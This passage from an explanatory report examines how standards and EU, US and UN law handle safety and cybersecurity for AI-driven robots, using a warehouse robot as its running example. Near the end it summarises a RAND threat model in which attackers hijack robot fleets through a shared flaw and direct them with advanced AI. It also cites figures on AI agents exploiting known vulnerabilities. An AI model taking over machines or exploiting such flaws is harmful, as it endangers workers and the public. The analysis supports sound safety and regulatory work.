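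AMLAS is thorough, but its scope is narrow. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system, notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Yet the argument assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, and engineers have to justify those elsewhere. AMLAS is also mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before anyone uses them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as an example, but leaves tests on a physical robot to future work.

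Some researchers want to use AI perception in the stop function itself. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because perception gives probable answers, while industrial standards require predictable behaviour. The paper's prototype uses a language model to translate written safety rules into checks that a program can carry out, and runs perception and control in two parallel channels on inexpensive hardware. The paper presents this as a step towards Performance Level d. As with any duplicated detector, the second channel protects against a broken chip but not against errors that both copies make.

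### The ISO and IEC work on AI

The main international document on AI in safety functions is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its example classification sorts AI first by what it does in the machine. The last column applies the classification to the warehouse robot.

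| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A network decides when the arm must stop |
| A2 | Works in that system but makes no decisions | A network looks for wear in the stop circuit |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers only during development | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it | A route planner takes the robot close to people, so it needs the stop more often |
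| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A label reader runs on a separate computer |

The second part of the classification concerns how well engineers can check the technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II also needs other methods, such as more testing. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report appeared, so the report offers no way to use such AI at levels A to C. One product can contain technology from several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

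AI that keeps learning during use is acceptable only at level D in this scheme, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. A robot that adjusts its person detector every night would need some other way to stop safely.

ISO and IEC are developing a follow-up, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, they are doing so because existing safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for companies to adopt. The joint working group includes experts in AI and in functional safety. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3 will give examples and cover in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

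Work on the specification has been slow. ISO and IEC deleted the original single project in May 2024 and registered Part 1 as a new project the same day. Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the specification is finished, a manufacturer that wants a neural network to control a safety stop has to work out much of the safety argument itself.

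### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

People who write a safety case usually want to sell or operate the machine, and they start from the conclusion that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer who has to show that the scanner detects people may test it in a clean hall without considering how dust affects it.

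The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Leveson's remedy is for engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe rather than safe. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" to draw attention to the dangers. Other specialists recommend listing "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim could be false, and keeping each one open until someone has evidence against it. For the warehouse robot, one defeater would be that someone with a technician's stolen password can change the distance limit.

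Independent reviewers can also help, but only if they look hard for mistakes. The Nimrod review also criticised the project's independent adviser. A company could give reviewers a budget for their own tests and pay them the same whether or not they approve the machine.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend that engineers state how confident they are in each claim. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that a stop fails once in ten million hours. They see a 10 per cent chance that a key assumption is wrong, such as that staff keep the scanner clean, and that the stop therefore fails once in 100,000 hours. The average is then about 1.1 failures per million hours, eleven times the claimed rate. Halving the claimed rate with better components would lower this average by only about 4 per cent, so the engineers would do better to check whether staff keep the scanner clean.

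## What do laws and standards require?

Before a company sells a robot in the European Union, it has to show that the robot meets legal requirements, and some of the company's duties continue for years afterwards. For the warehouse robot, these obligations come mainly from laws on machinery, cybersecurity and AI, which take effect in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
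| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Makers of connected products |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines, including many integrators |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of such AI |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products |
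| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and matching rules for machinery | Makers of those products |

### Protecting machines against tampering

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, reduce them, document the result and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine complies.

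A section on "protection against corruption" covers unwanted changes to software, data and signals. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer has to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. For the warehouse robot, that data would include the distance at which it stops for people.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazard. The regulation does not specify how skilled an attacker manufacturers must expect. A manufacturer could hardly call an attack on a robot that requires no login unforeseeable, since researchers have found this flaw in many robots. It would have a stronger argument if the attacker used a method of deceiving laser scanners that was invented after the sale.

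The regulation requires a machine to record changes to its software, and a log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Such a log could help investigators find out whether someone tampered with a robot before an accident. But the regulation limits the log's use to proving compliance to the authorities, so an injured worker may need another legal route to see it.

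The regulation excludes cars, most household appliances, and machines specially designed for the military or police. Other laws cover some of these products.

### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation has additional rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must consider how the behaviour could change after the sale, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose software carries out safety functions must record data about the software's safety decisions and keep them for a year.

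These rules also affect who checks the machine. A manufacturer can do its own assessment of an ordinary device for detecting people if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has listed as a way to meet the law. If a safety component uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

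The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a person detector that retrains itself every night, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that was trained in the laboratory and never changes afterwards. Such a network is easier to test, but it can still miss a crouching worker, so exempting it from independent assessment would leave out much of the risk from learned components.

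### How the 2026 Omnibus changed the AI rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI, including risk management, checks on training data, human oversight and protection against attacks. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the direct scope of these high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip, machine makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but companies designing robots today have to prepare for the requirements without knowing their final wording.

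The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function. According to its introductory text, the AI's intended purpose, as determined by its provider, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only efficiency or convenience does not qualify. A route planner that takes the warehouse robot close to people might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if its maker describes it as a time-saving tool. The ISO and IEC report on AI in safety functions, by contrast, counts such a planner as able to affect safety.

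From December 2027, the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses cover certain software that assigns tasks to workers or monitors their performance, which could include software that sets the pace in a robotic warehouse. They also cover AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. AI in surgical robots remains subject to both the AI Act and medical device law.

### Fixing flaws and reporting attacks

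The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. Based on a risk assessment, manufacturers will have to ensure that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold. They will also have to keep a list of software components, fix flaws without delay and provide security updates during a support period. This period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and is normally at least five years.

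Most of these duties start in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. When a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

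The 24-hour reporting period starts when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so Olivier Laflamme's demonstration on his own Unitree robots would not by itself have started it. This keeps the authorities from receiving too many reports of minor bugs, but they may not hear about a dangerous flaw until after an attack.

Six days before the deadline, ComplexDiscovery wrote that the reporting platform still had no published web address and would not accept automated reports at launch. It also noted that, on a plain reading of the law, fines for violations apply only from 11 December 2027.

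### What the technical standards add

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, had no cybersecurity requirements in its 2011 edition. The 2025 edition includes them where a breach could affect safety, so they apply if an intruder can change the robot's speed limit but not if the intruder only copies camera images. Following the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the EU Machinery Regulation only if the European Commission has listed the European version, and only for the requirements that version covers. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers have to assess risks using current technical standards until harmonised standards are available.

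IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial security, divides responsibility among three groups. Suppliers must develop products securely and handle flaws that others report. Integrators must configure and maintain systems securely. Plant operators must run a security programme, divide their networks into zones and control the connections between them. The series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

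The security levels in IEC 62443 run from 1, protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Unlike Performance Levels, they don't specify a failure rate. A robot's stop function can meet Performance Level d even if the robot has no protection against someone using a stolen password, so a buyer has to ask about both the Performance Level and the security level.

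Neither standard solves the problem of a humanoid that falls over when it loses power. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. ISO began work on it in 2025, and a new standard usually takes about three years. In the meantime, manufacturers have to justify their own safe state, for example by showing that the robot can sit down before its motors switch off.

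### A flaw found three years after the sale

Suppose a company buys 200 warehouse robots in March 2028. In March 2031 a researcher discovers that anyone on the robots' wireless network can make the robots stop closer to people. Nobody is known to have used the flaw.

The maker has to fix the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act because the robots are still within their support period. It does not yet have to send a warning. If another customer then finds that an intruder has used the flaw, the maker must send one within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack. It must also tell affected customers about the attack and how to protect themselves.

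Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker with reason to believe that the robots never complied must also immediately correct, withdraw or recall them, and inform the national authorities if people are at risk. An unprotected distance limit would probably count as non-compliance. If the robots complied when sold but a new kind of attack has made them dangerous, the authorities can still order the maker to act.

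If the robots, conveyors and gates work as a single system, the law treats the whole system as a machine and the integrator, the company that combined them, as its manufacturer. The integrator therefore has to check that the robot maker's update works safely with the rest of the system. If the update made the arm react more slowly, the required protective distance would increase, and some of the gates might be too close to the arm.

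The employer must protect its workers even before an update exists. EU directives on workplace safety, which member states put into national law, require employers to assess risks and keep equipment safe throughout its use. The employer could disconnect the robots from the wireless network, provided they still stop safely, or take them out of service. If the employer is covered by NIS 2, the EU directive on network security, it may also have to report a significant incident within 24 hours.

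An employer that writes its own fix becomes a manufacturer in law, and takes on a manufacturer's responsibilities, if the fix is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires either new protective devices involving changes to the safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. An ordinary security update from the maker should not count, but the maker may still have to repeat safety tests before releasing it.

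The duties change considerably if the company bought the robots before 11 December 2027. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers products sold before that date only if someone substantially modifies them later, but that the reporting duty applies whenever they were sold. The table assumes that nobody has substantially modified the robots.

| First sold | Machinery rules at sale | Must the maker fix the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act? | Must the maker report known attacks? |
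|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | The older directive | No | Yes |
| June 2027 | Machinery Regulation | No | Yes |
| March 2028 | Machinery Regulation | Yes, during the support period | Yes |

The authorities could still require action on the two earlier robots under machinery law if the flaw endangered people, but the robots' owners could not rely on the Cyber Resilience Act to get an update.

A similar gap opens when support ends. The maker must still report attacks it learns about, but the act no longer requires it to handle the flaws they exploit. The standard for machine controls assumes a service life of 20 years, so a robot with only five years of support could spend most of its life without guaranteed security updates. Buyers should compare the support period with how long they intend to keep the robot.

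If a flaw in an AI system or robot leads to an injury, the new EU Product Liability Directive may help the victim. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims do not have to prove negligence. A maker can be liable for failing to provide a necessary security update that was within its control. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, though courts can ease this burden in complex cases.

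### The United States and UN vehicle rules

The United States regulates robots by sector, and its clearest security duties concern medical devices. Since March 2023, a company seeking FDA permission to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, list the software components, and show that it has processes for keeping the device secure. If a critical flaw could cause uncontrolled risks, the company must provide a fix as soon as possible instead of waiting for the next regular update. These rules do not cover a surgical robot approved earlier unless its maker changes it enough to need a new FDA review.

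The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Under rules amended in 2025, companies have five days to report serious crashes and must report many less serious ones monthly. These reports can reveal a problem, but only after a crash. Carmakers must also recall vehicles with safety defects, including software defects, as Cruise did. NHTSA publishes advice on vehicle cybersecurity but has no binding general standard for it.

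UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity is mandatory in the EU and several other markets, but not in the United States. It requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. The approval lasts at most three years, and carmakers must report detected attacks to the authorities at least once a year. In the EU, the rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

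OSHA has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules for guarding machines and locking out their energy sources, which it applied to Ajin after Regina Elsea's death. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA could argue that a published flaw in a robot's stop function is such a hazard, but that argument seems to be untested. CISA and its partners have published guidance on AI in industrial plants, but it is voluntary.

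### Can a robot stay compliant when attackers improve?

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Cyber Resilience Act checks compliance at the wrong time. A robot can have no known exploitable flaws on the day of sale, and an AI agent may find a new one a week later. Because the robot has not changed, nothing triggers a new conformity assessment, and it keeps its CE mark. He proposes that the certificate instead show that a defending AI agent continuously tests and protects the product.

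His employer sells such an agent, and he overstates how static the law is. Manufacturers must update their risk assessment as appropriate during the support period and keep fixing flaws. It is reasonable to expect them to consider better attack tools in those updates. The CE mark is also not a guarantee that nobody will ever find a flaw.

His evidence about AI agents is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He cites a 2024 study in which an agent exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when given descriptions of them, but only 7 per cent without the descriptions. On two harder tests, the best systems succeeded about 13 and 20 per cent of the time. These figures may understate what newer models can do, and an agent that succeeds once in five attempts is still useful to an attacker who can run it thousands of times.

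The criticized weakness is therefore real, but it does not mean that every robot needs an AI defender, which could make changes that interfere with safety functions. Regulators could instead require independent security tests every few years, or sooner if a new attack method affects a whole class of robots. Under the UN vehicle rules, approval of a carmaker's security processes already expires after a set period, though renewing that approval does not involve retesting every car.

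### The cost to small manufacturers

Much of the cost of compliance is the same however many robots a company sells. Suppose that documenting and testing a new robot costs €100,000. A company that sells 5,000 of them spends €20 per robot, while one that sells 50 spends €2,000. A small company may also have nobody on duty at the weekend to handle a report of an attack. If the rules drive such companies out of the market, buyers will have fewer suppliers to choose from, and more robots may share the same flaws.

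EU law makes some allowances for smaller companies. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts micro and small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline and allows them to use simpler documentation. The Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies when they set fees. Small manufacturers can also buy certified safety controllers instead of developing their own.

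A complete exemption for small companies would be hard to justify, because their robot arms are no less dangerous than those made by large ones. Public funding for shared testing laboratories or standard security software would be a better way to help, since it would reduce their costs without weakening protection.

### Restricting what robots can do

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider stricter measures. They worry that an attacker could exploit a shared flaw to take over large numbers of robots and use advanced AI to direct them. They think the greatest danger would come from robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

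They suggest regulating this combination carefully or banning it in sensitive places, and banning armed, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian use. Other options include accepting software updates only at authorised wired charging stations, blocking unauthorised wireless connections, and limiting speed and force. They also propose giving each robot only the functions its job requires. A floor-cleaning robot without arms can do much less damage than a humanoid if someone takes it over.

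Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that most, if not all, restrictions on combinations of capabilities would have economic costs, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Companies could design around a legal definition, malicious builders could ignore it, and inspectors might not be able to check millions of machines. People also disagree about when AGI will arrive, which makes it hard to decide how much economic benefit to give up now.

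Some of the proposals could create new weaknesses. Vermeer and colleagues want robots to have receivers for wireless shutdown and keep-away signals, so people can stop a hijacked machine. An attacker who sent the same signals might halt a whole fleet or steer drones away from where they need to land. The receivers would need strong authentication and a safe response to false or missing signals.

Limiting robots to the functions they need is the most practical of these ideas, because it helps against today's attackers whether or not AGI arrives. A regulator could require the maker of the warehouse robot to justify each radio connection, each sensor and any speed above what the job requires. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to limit the ways attackers can reach a product, but it does not require them to justify a robot's physical capabilities, such as the strength to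 lift a person.
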